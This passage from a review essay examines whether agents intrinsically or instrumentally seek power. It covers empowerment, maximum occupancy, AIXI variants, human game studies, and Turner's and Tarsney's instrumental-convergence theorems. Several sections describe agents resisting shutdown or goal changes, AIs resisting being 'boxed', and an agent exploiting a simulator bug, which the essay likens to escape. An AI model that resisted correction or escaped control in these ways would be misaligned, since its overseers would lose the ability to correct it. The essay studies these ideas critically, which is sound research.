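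Kappen reports that the collisions in all of the paper's examples are elastic, meaning that the particles bounce, and adds that if the walls did absorb paths, the clever behaviour would come entirely from the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, but this is consistent with both absorbing and elastic walls, because a bouncing particle never leaves the region either. Walls are also a more natural explanation for the behaviour of the particle in the box than for that of the pole, since no wall holds the pole upright.

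Kappen also notes that the step-by-step sum no longer holds if the calculation leaves out some of the variables that affect the motion. This might explain the two puzzles with discs, but he thinks it can't explain the box or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. The published formula therefore may not explain why their software behaved as it did in the simulations.

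Tiomkin and colleagues consider a variant that avoids the problem. The agent gives the system a kick at the start of each path, and the score is the mutual information between the kick and the path that follows, which they show is a generalized form of empowerment. Even with equally strong noise everywhere, this score varies from place to place, because some states amplify a kick more than others. But the modified objective rewards control, and no longer rewards variety that comes from chance.

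### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. On this view, food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. The value of a state *s* under a policy is

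V(s) = E Σ γ^*t* [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over all future steps *t* and E is the average over what may happen. H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the agent has chosen. The action weight α is positive, the state weight β is zero or more, and γ is the discount factor.

The entropy formula follows from three requirements. A rare path must have a higher reward than a common one, the reward must change smoothly with the path's probability, and the expected reward for a long path must be the sum of the expected rewards for its parts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only a logarithm of the probability meets all three.

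Unlike an empowerment-maximizing agent, which only needs to have options, an agent that maximizes path entropy is rewarded for behaving unpredictably. Its best policy chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the value of what follows.

In the two-room world, with α at 1, β at 0, γ at 0.9 and entropy measured in bits, the right-hand doorway is worth 10 bits, the left-hand doorway about 7.1 and shutdown zero. The occupancy-maximizing agent ranks these options in the same order as the agent that counted routes, but it behaves differently. It goes right about 85% of the time and left about 14% of the time, and it shuts itself down roughly once in 600 runs. With γ at 0.99, it looks much further ahead, and the chance that it goes left falls to about one in a billion.

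A small change to the formula would remove the preference for options. Many reinforcement learning methods measure how far a policy departs from a default policy instead of measuring its entropy directly. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, a state with four actions can score no higher than a state with one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with only this objective would wander at random and ignore even fatal dangers. So an entropy term alone doesn't make a training objective option-keeping.

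### Agents that keep moving

In the main experiments β was zero, so only the variety of the agent's actions counted. One agent moved around a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. It had nine possible moves and lost one unit of energy per step. It visited all four rooms, and went almost straight to food when its energy ran low. A second agent was rewarded for eating and given enough random moves to survive as long on average as the first. It spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which moved purely at random, starved before it had seen much of the grid.

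In another grid, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy-maximizing mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food, circling clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive used the same strategy but went clockwise about 90% of the time.

Unlike empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle rewards using options as well as having them. The difference is easiest to see with the cart and pole. In this version, the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of the track. The occupancy-maximizing cart swung the pole from side to side. An empowerment-maximizing cart kept the pole close to upright, where it had the most options, and made small corrections. In the four rooms, an empowerment-maximizing agent likewise alternated between the middle of a room and the food.

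The method also worked for a simulated four-legged robot. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already rewards action entropy, and set all ordinary rewards to zero. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin. When they added food and a limited energy supply, it walked directly to the food before wandering off again. An objective that contains no goal can thus produce goal-directed behaviour, provided that the agent needs some resource to keep moving.

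When one of the four rooms was noisy, so that an agent inside jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did, agents with a higher β spent more time there. More far-sighted agents, with γ closer to 1, spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. When half of the cart's track was noisy, agents with a higher β again spent more time on the noisy side, and for some settings this shortened their lives considerably.

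In a final experiment, the agent had a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened or closed a fence around it. With β at 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since pulling the lever was just another action. With β equal to α, it left the fence open nearly all the time, even though it gave up some use of the lever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the objective rewarded the agent for the pet's unpredictability, regardless of whether the pet benefited from its freedom. The agent could have earned the same reward by switching on a random number generator.

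### When variety and control come apart

Two more rooms show how much these objectives can differ. Room A has four buttons, and each one sends the agent to a different state. Room B also has four buttons, but pressing any of them sends the agent to one of sixteen states at random. The table gives the scores in bits for a single step, with the agent equally likely to press each button.

| | Room A | Room B |
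|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next state | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertainty left once the action is known | 0 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1 and β = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1 and β = 1 | 2 | 6 |

Room B has more possible futures, but the agent cannot influence which one happens. An objective that rewards the variety of next states would send the agent into Room B, while empowerment would send it into Room A. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the rooms score equally when β is 0, because the four buttons in Room B count even though they make no difference. When β is 1, Room B scores much higher.

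In the table, empowerment is the first row minus the second, while causal path entropy leaves out this subtraction. The two ideas are nearly the same only where little of the variety comes from chance, though a commenter in the LessWrong thread who worked on empowerment called them "essentially identical".

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would make their objective similar to empowerment, because it would penalize unpredictable results. With β at −½, Rooms A and B score 2 and 0, as they do for empowerment, though the exact match is a coincidence of these numbers. The two objectives still differ in a room with four buttons that do nothing, where the agent's empowerment is zero but the maximum occupancy principle gives it 2 bits, whatever the value of β.

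An agent in Room B has many possible outcomes but no power, because it can't bring about any particular one. An agent that maximizes raw variety could therefore give up power, as the carts with a high β did when they moved to the side where their controls often failed. Objectives that reward variety encourage power-seeking only to the extent that control is a good way to produce variety over the long run.

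### Comparisons with active inference

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares both objectives with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An active inference agent acts to reach states it prefers, such as being well fed, and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. The paper tests all three kinds of agent in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it.

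The occupancy-maximizing agent roamed widely when it had more than 15 of a possible 30 energy units and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent usually stayed near one food source. Making its choices less random helped it live longer but reduced the area it covered. When its randomness was set so that the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly, the occupancy-maximizing agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. This suggests that random choices alone don't make an agent explore widely.

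The empowerment-maximizing agent also stayed near one food source, but this is weaker evidence about its objective, because the agent looked only five steps ahead and the two sources were eight steps apart. A longer horizon would have taken too much computation. The comparison also used β = 0 throughout, so it didn't test for an attraction to noise. Moreno-Bote helped originate the maximum occupancy principle, so the same comparison from other groups would be useful, as would tests in larger worlds.

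Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the three theories have more in common than such experiments suggest, because in each the agent maximizes some kind of entropy under a constraint. In empowerment, the constraint is that the agent must control the variety. In active inference, the agent must also stay within the range of states that keeps it going. Kiefer thinks the maximum occupancy principle has a constraint too, though a hidden one.

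Kiefer's argument concerns how the experiments represent death. In these simulations, a dead agent stays in one state with a single action forever, so its future has no entropy and an agent maximizing the objective avoids death. In a physical world, however, a body becomes more disordered as it falls apart. Kiefer concludes that an agent that simply maximizes entropy would be expected to seek death, unless its designer has already defined a boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

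How much this matters depends on β. When β is 0, disorder in the agent's remains adds nothing to its score, because only the agent's own actions count and a dead agent takes none. When β is positive, the disorder counts if the designer's list of states includes what happens to the remains. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that the survival pressure comes from how the model treats terminal states. An occupancy-maximizing agent therefore needs no explicit instruction to stay alive, but its designer must decide what counts as an action and when the actions end.

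## The view that keeping options open is the basic drive

In the experiments on empowerment, path entropy and maximum occupancy, a designer chose to reward agents for keeping their options open. Wissner-Gross goes further and claims that a drive of this kind underlies intelligence in general, whether or not anybody programs it in. If he is right, goals are a by-product of power-seeking rather than the other way around.

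### Control before intelligence

Wissner-Gross's 2013 talk, published by TED as *A new equation for intelligence*, starts with a thought experiment. Aliens who know nothing about life on Earth watch the planet through telescopes for billions of years. Asteroids keep hitting it until about the year 2000, when those on a collision course start to swerve or blow up before they arrive. The aliens would need a physical theory to explain the change. Wissner-Gross thinks it would be a theory of intelligence, and he offers his formula F = T∇S_τ as its central equation.

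The talk then turns to the usual story about dangerous machines, which goes back to *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". In that story, people build intelligent machines, which then decide to take over. Wissner-Gross says in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* that "we may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong". He thinks the urge to take control of all possible futures is more fundamental than intelligence, and that general intelligence may emerge from it.

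He explains goals in a similar way. A traveller goes through a narrow tunnel because there is more to do on the other side, and an investor ties up money now to have more of it later. Suppose an agent is in a yard with ten places to stand, and a tunnel five steps long leads from the yard to a field with a thousand. An agent that looks only three steps ahead stays out, because entering the tunnel would reduce its options, but one that looks far enough ahead to reach the field goes in. An observer would say the agent's goal was to get through the tunnel, but its objective includes neither the tunnel nor the field. In one of the talk's demonstrations, a simulated fleet of ships discovers the Panama Canal in this way. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross says the software "actually self-determines what its own objective is".

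On this view, intelligence comes from avoiding confinement, so an intelligent machine will resist being confined, whatever its builders wanted it for. Wissner-Gross told io9 that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", and that an AI able to rewrite itself might tend to get better at maximizing its future possibilities. He describes an early experiment in which an agent on a pogo stick found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation, and likens this to an AI trying to escape. But agents with ordinary goals also exploit bugs in simulators, so the incident isn't evidence for his explanation over others.

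His example from outside his own software is the game of Go. He says the best programs of the time chose the move that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". The example shows that options are useful to a player that already has a goal, in this case winning. A program that only kept as many continuations open as possible would not favor the ones it wins.

The claim that intelligence emerges from the urge to keep options open also has a problem, because the software must already be able to predict many possible futures to work out which way to push. Inside Science notes that a system has to do this very quickly to behave intelligently. Prediction is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so the software starts with much of the intelligence that the urge is supposed to produce.

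The drive to keep options open might still explain why intelligence evolves. Wissner-Gross appeals to the theory of the cognitive niche, on which some environmental changes happen too fast for natural selection to keep up, so only organisms that model their surroundings can adapt in time. An animal that gains from having options would then gain from foreseeing them. This claim is more modest, and it depends on whether animals have such a drive.

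### A guide for animals that can't wait for evolution

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had reached a similar idea from biology eight years earlier. Natural selection works largely through which animals die before they reproduce. Klyubin and colleagues doubt that this provides enough feedback, because populations are often small, the number of possible behaviours is enormous, and one mistake can be fatal.

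Their central hypothesis is that there is "a local and universal utility function" that helps individuals survive. A utility function scores situations. This one is local because an animal could work it out from its own near future, without knowing the rest of the world or waiting to see whether its offspring survive. It is universal because its definition is the same for every species, even those with bodies as different as a bat's and a bacterium's.

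A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money in the bank. Each of these measures works for only one kind of creature, but Klyubin and colleagues suggest that sugar, status and money all give the creature more options. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive longer, so it can reach more places. Status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things. Empowerment is their attempt to measure this common factor. For somebody who doesn't know what to do, they recommend actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. On this view, an agent seeks power by default, before it has any particular goal.

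The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* estimates that people reproduce around a hundred billion neural clock cycles after birth, which is too far ahead for a brain that runs on 20 watts to plan. But the brain can seek power now, and doing so helps with nearly any final goal.

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues speculate that an empowerment-like principle may first guide evolution toward useful behaviours and then develop into the specific drives of hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation. They also give their own version of the tunnel example, in which a predator uses up time and energy chasing its prey. The chase lowers its empowerment in the short term, but the meal prolongs its life and so raises its empowerment in the long term.

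Salge and colleagues later named this the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. It holds that natural selection has shaped living things so that, when they have no particular goal, they act "as if they were maximising their empowerment". They give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. People don't reach this preference by imagining their whole life with and without one. The hypothesis also predicts an aversion to death, since a dead organism has no empowerment.

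The claim is that organisms behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. Salge and colleagues don't propose that living things actually compute their empowerment, and Klyubin and colleagues thought this unlikely. Even for the weaker "as if" claim, Salge and colleagues said in 2013 that the evidence was not conclusive. They suggested checking whether simulated agents that maximize empowerment behave like real animals, and whether people have more empowerment in the situations they prefer.

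Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't make option-keeping the ultimate source of all goals. Animals would have the drive because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and when the two conflict, reproduction can take priority. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. This doesn't give the salmon more options over any time horizon, so the goal of spawning must have another origin.

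### What people do in an alchemy game

The largest test on humans, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. A new element stays in the player's inventory for good. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gives no reward for discoveries, yet the average player tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements, and nine players found all 720.

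Brändle and colleagues defined the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements it can help make. Combining life with clay gives a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while combining life with space gives an alien, which leads only to a UFO. If players care about empowerment, they should prefer the first combination.

Players can't see the list of recipes, so they have to rely on common sense. To imitate that common sense, the researchers trained two neural networks on some of the recipes, using word representations learned from Wikipedia. One network predicted whether a combination would work, and the other what it would make. The researchers then paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and calculated how well different motives predicted which one the player chose.

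They also ran two smaller versions of an earlier edition of the game with paid participants. Tiny Alchemy kept the meaningful names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels used the same recipes with scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Vode" and "Flut". In the table, "uncertainty" means a preference for elements the player has rarely used, and a higher coefficient means a stronger influence on players' choices.

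| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Meaningful names and pictures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment for new elements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The preference for empowering elements disappeared when players could not guess what an element might lead to, which makes sense if they had been using their knowledge of the world to look ahead. Players of the original game were also more likely to continue after finding empowering elements (coefficient 0.41), while recent success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop (−0.31).

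A simpler explanation is that players just want their combinations to work. A combination that produces nothing has no empowerment, so the two motives are hard to separate. Brändle and colleagues repeated the analysis with successful choices paired only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but the coefficient was only 0.08. This analysis used the true recipes instead of the networks' guesses, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.38, but it suggests that much of the original effect may have come from players trying combinations that were likely to work.

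The study is good evidence that people explore by looking for things that lead to more things, but not that they want to dominate anyone. Little Alchemy 2 has no opponents, elements never run out, and making one takes nothing away from other players. The study also doesn't show that players value options for their own sake, because someone who only wants to collect as many elements as possible should still look for the empowering ones first. Participants in Tiny Alchemy had this incentive, since they were paid for new elements, and they behaved much like the unpaid players. Brändle and colleagues add that players may have set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, or may have wanted to learn how the game works.

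A newer study has a similar limitation. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 26 children and 24 adults played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being given an objective. In both groups, players with higher empowerment scores also achieved more, for example by making tools. But the score added up a player's control over every situation the player had met and treated untried actions as giving little control, so players who explored more would tend to score higher, whatever their motive.

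The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often put goals into words ("I need meat!") achieved considerably more (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and Lidayan and colleagues point out that motivated children may just talk more about goals. Still, the correlation is a hint that goals help to drive exploration and don't merely result from it.

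### Does an ideal agent maximize empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) try to establish the connection mathematically. They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect reward-maximizing agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

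In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Its self-model, written ζ, is a weighted mixture of policies that it updates after every action. It takes the action that would be best if it behaved afterwards as the self-model predicts.

The argument has four steps:

1. Add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that depends on the divergence between the optimal policy π* and the self-model ζ. The divergence is D(π*‖ζ) = Σ π*(a) ln[π*(a)/ζ(a)], summed over the actions *a*. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.
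2. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*. The divergence falls to zero, and the agent ends up behaving like AIXI.
3. Variational empowerment is the estimate of empowerment that Mohamed and Rezende compute with a decoder. Treat the self-model as the decoder. The estimate is then 𝓔 = I − ΣD(π*‖ζ), where I is the true mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, and the sum runs over the steps up to the horizon.
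4. A smaller divergence means a larger 𝓔. An agent that learns to act optimally therefore maximizes its variational empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that power-seeking can be intrinsic to a universal agent, and contrast this with Turner and colleagues' account, in which power is a means to reward. Hayashi (2025) goes further in slides, saying that an agent can't reach AIXI without maximizing empowerment.

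The fourth step doesn't support this conclusion, because reducing one part of 𝓔, the divergence, doesn't change the other part, the mutual information, and only the mutual information distinguishes a place with many exits from a dead end. The divergence depends on how well the agent predicts the optimal policy, while the mutual information depends on what the agent's actions can do from where it is.

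For example, suppose an agent in the two-room world plays many rounds of fixed length with Thorstad's rewards, under which shutdown is worth the most. At the start of each round it has three moves with different results, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The optimal policy is to shut down at once. If the self-model initially gives this move a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit and 𝓔 is about 0.58 bits. As the self-model improves, the divergence falls to zero and 𝓔 rises to about 1.58 bits.

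With the same three moves as before, the agent enters the one state where its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximized empowerment would have entered one of the rooms and kept 1 bit of empowerment. So driving the divergence to zero only makes the empowerment estimate more accurate. To keep its options open, the agent would also have to compare the estimates for different states and move toward the state with the highest one. Mohamed and Rezende's agents do this because their designers used the estimate as the reward.

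Hayashi and Takahashi write that the extra term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that a designer can adjust its weight so that reward eventually dominates. They also write that an empowerment-seeking agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward prefers the one with more control. This is true of an agent whose objective includes the mutual information, but AIXI's objective includes only reward. AIXI would prefer the region with more control if control led to more reward later, and would otherwise be indifferent.

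The earlier steps have problems too. The abstract describes the extra term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the original Self-AIXI doesn't include it, since the paper's own equations recover the original only when the term's weight is zero. Treating the self-model as a decoder is also questionable, because a policy predicts what the agent will do next, while a decoder infers what it has already done. Suppose an agent presses one of four buttons at random, and each button leads to a different room. The policy gives each button a probability of one quarter, but a decoder that is given the room can identify the button with certainty.

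Even the convergence in the second step is in doubt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticizes the original proof for unjustified assumptions and proposes a repair in which the agent sometimes acts at random and comes close to optimal behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that in some environments Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI.

Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, so their case rests entirely on the derivation. Apart from it, they only remark that maximizing reward often requires control, and an agent needs no drive beyond the reward to seek control for that reason.

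### One behaviour, several possible causes

The same difficulty affects the evidence from animals, games and simulations. Behaviour that looks like option-keeping can have other causes, and an objective that reproduces many behaviours need not be what produces them in nature. Nobody could have told from the movements of Jung and colleagues' pendulum whether its controller was designed to maximize empowerment or simply to get the pendulum upright. A chimpanzee might likewise seek status because it wants food, mates or safety, without any general interest in options.

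Defenders of the view can reply that their explanation is simpler. Klyubin and colleagues stress that they defined empowerment the same way in every experiment, whether the task was to keep a pole upright, shape a simulated sensor or help a robot dog detect a book. The rival explanation needs a different goal for each task. Klyubin and colleagues also say that they are offering a principle and not a biological mechanism, so empowerment could be useful for prediction even if no brain calculates anything like it.

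Simplicity is an advantage, but the explanation is more flexible than it looks. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model, and acknowledge that with a long enough horizon the model also covers the pursuit of specific targets. The hunting predator loses empowerment at one horizon and gains it at another. Anyone who chooses the horizon after seeing the behaviour can make the theory fit a great deal. A stricter test would fix the horizon first and then look for behaviour that contradicts the theory.

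Retreating to "as if" also gives up the claim that matters most for power-seeking, which is that an agent would hold on to its options even when a goal required it to give them up. Klyubin and colleagues consider the task of letting a pole drop to the right, which is easy but which a cart that maximizes empowerment would not do. They answer that upright is still the best starting position, because a cart can drop a raised pole much more easily than it can raise a fallen one. That is a good reason to keep the pole up until somebody decides where it should go. But it makes the options valuable for the sake of goals that may come later, which is close to how Turner and colleagues explain power-seeking without any special drive.

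## The view that ordinary goals lead agents to keep options open

The case for keeping a pole upright until somebody decides where it should go is an example of a more general argument, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2012. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives, gathers resources, learns more and stops others from changing its goal. Tarsney illustrates the last point with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If somebody reverses that goal, there will probably be fewer paperclips. The general argument is known as instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means.

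Some goals call for shutting down at once, so the claim that goals lead agents to keep their options open can only be about most goals. There are infinitely many goals, but Turner and colleagues found a way to count them.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

In the two-room world, Thorstad's agent shut itself down because shutdown had the highest reward. If the rewards of shutdown and the upper position on the right are swapped, an agent that cares about the long run should go right instead. The same swap turns every reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up into a different one that favours the upper position, and no two become the same. So the reward functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour that one position.

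Turner and colleagues generalize this into a proof:

1. Take any reward function and list all the ways of rearranging its values among the states.
2. Compare two moves that lead into separate parts of the world, one small and one large. The large part has to contain a copy of the small one. This means that, after some renaming of states, an agent in the large part can do everything it could have done in the small part.
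3. Whenever a rearrangement makes the small part the better choice, exchange the rewards of the matching states. The large part is now the better choice.
4. Each rearrangement has its own partner, so at least as many favour the large part as favour the small one.

The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, because an agent there can do everything the left-hand room allows and can also stay at the upper position. Going right therefore tends to beat going left, however far ahead the agent looks. Exact copies are hard to find in more complicated worlds, but another version of the theorem has weaker requirements. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, we only need to compare the places where it could end up. In the game Pac-Man, where the player dies on touching a ghost, shutdown is just one of these places and staying alive leaves thousands of others, so avoiding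 the ghost is best under most reward functions.

"Most" can be a modest majority. Suppose each position in the two-room world has an independent reward that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, going right is then best for about 47% of goals, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. The theorem also concerns where agents end up, not how they get there. A robot with a random goal may well pass through a particular spot in a room, but it will rarely settle there because there are many other spots.

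### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They write this average-goal power as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward an agent can earn from state *s* if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

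The "readiness" score in the two-room world is average-goal power with γ = 1 and uniformly distributed rewards. It is 1/2 in shutdown and 2/3 in the right-hand room. In the left-hand room it is 7/12, because an agent that prefers the upper position there can only visit it every other step.

Turner and colleagues give two reasons for preferring average-goal power to empowerment. First, empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and in some worlds it alternates between two values as the horizon changes from odd to even. Second, it can fail to measure control over intermediate states. Suppose an agent passes through one of two black states and then one of two red states. In the first world, its choice of black state determines the red state, while in the second it chooses each separately. Empowerment is the same in both worlds because the agent can reach the same number of states at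 any given step. But if there are rewards in one black state and in the red state that doesn't follow from it in the first world, only an agent in the second world can collect both, so average-goal power is higher there. Turner and colleagues grant that empowerment might handle this case too if it counted whole paths.

A move toward more power isn't always the best move for most goals. In one example, an agent can move to a place with access to three lasting outcomes or to a place with access to only two of them. The first place gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but moving to the second is best for two goals out of three because going to the first would be a detour.

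### One outcome or three

A simple fork shows the difference between counting options and valuing them. The left branch leads to one outcome and the right branch to three. An agent's goal gives each outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the right branch holds the best one three times in four. The expected value of the best outcome is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right. In general, the chance that all *n* values fall below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the expected best of *n* outcomes is n/(n + 1).

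The expected best value levels off quickly, whereas empowerment, which is log₂ *n* here, keeps growing. It levels off because the values follow a uniform distribution, under which no outcome can be worth more than 1. If the values instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The expected best value is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which has no limit and grows roughly like the logarithm of *n*.

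| Outcomes | Empowerment in bits | Expected best, uniform values | Expected best, exponential values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 | 7.49 |

With uniform values, going from 100 outcomes to 1,000 is worth less than 0.01, so hardly any cost would be worth paying for it. With exponential values it is worth 2.3, more than twice the value of an average outcome. (Turner and colleagues define average-goal power only for bounded rewards, but a bounded distribution with a long tail behaves similarly until *n* becomes very large.)

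If the values of outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and ties don't occur, a branch with *n* outcomes beats a branch with one outcome in n/(n + 1) of cases, however widely the values are spread. But the spread determines how much an agent would give up for more options. A theorem about which move is best for most goals therefore reveals little about how strongly agents will seek power.

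### Who does the averaging

An agent told to maximize average-goal power has an option-keeping objective if the values of all outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Its score then depends on which outcomes it can reach, not on what they contain. The same is true of an agent that will receive a random goal later. For example, a household robot waiting for instructions should stay where it can carry out many of them.

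An agent that already knows its goal needn't maximize average-goal power. Suppose 400 agents with random goals arrive at the fork. About 300 go right, and about 100 go left because their favourite outcome is there. Those 100 give up the three outcomes on the right but lose nothing they wanted. If all 400 were maximizing average-goal power instead, they would all go right. An observer who doesn't know the agents' goals averages over them, but the agents don't have to compute that average or care about it.

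Uncertainty about the world can give an agent with a fixed goal a similar reason to wait. Someone who wants the best meal in town but hasn't tried the restaurants shouldn't book one for the whole week. Here the agent itself averages over how good each option might be, and it stops having this reason to keep them open once it finds out.

### Agents that don't optimize perfectly

The 2021 theorem assumes that agents find the best policy, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, retargetability. A decision-making method with adjustable settings, such as a utility function, is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that favours A can be rearranged into one that favours B. If each setting that favours A has *n* such rearrangements, and none of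 these overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost on the left or go right and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. An agent that *minimizes* utility also chooses fruit in four cases out of six. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the others. Turner and Tadepalli prove results of this kind for every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. They also confirm a conjecture from the 2021 paper that if one direction offers 500 times as many options, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

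The result even covers an agent with no preferences that picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about. This agent usually ends up in the larger set, but it must be able to carry out its choice. Turner and Tadepalli note that driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. The tendency comes from combining competence with a large set of possible targets.

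Whether most settings favour keeping options open also depends on what they attach rewards to. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player survives only by climbing down the ladder. If the settings attach rewards to the moves themselves, most settings lead to the player's death, because four of the five moves do. If they attach rewards to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability through rewards for moves less worrying, and also less useful, than retargetability through rewards for later screens.

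The same game shows why better training might strengthen the tendency. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, with a key in the first room and a sword further on. A player that values the key more can stay in the first room, and if the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. But swapping the values has this effect only if the training method can find the sword. DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward of this kind could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that methods become more retargetable as they become more capable, because people want systems they can point at many different tasks. The speculation concerns systems that can be directed at different outcomes in the wider world, unlike a thermostat, which can only be set to different temperatures.

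### When one position offers more power than another

Tarsney asks how much we can conclude from the argument if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agents maximize expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. Their goals are random, and he assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued highly, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agents aren't indifferent between all outcomes. At each point in the tree, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to the final outcomes. Tarsney uses these sets to compare points in the tree in four ways.

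| A position offers more power if its set of lotteries … | Agents with random goals … |
|---|---|
| contains the other set and more | are more likely to choose it |
| extends beyond the other set in every direction | almost certainly choose it |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | are at least as likely to choose it |
| extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | are more likely to choose it |

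The third ranking shows that extra options don't always make a move more likely. Suppose one move gives prizes A, B and C with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other move lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same prizes, with chances (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the first move's lottery with A and B swapped. Yet agents that prefer A make the first move and agents that prefer B make the second, so each move is equally likely. The additional lottery only helps agents that would have made the second move anyway.

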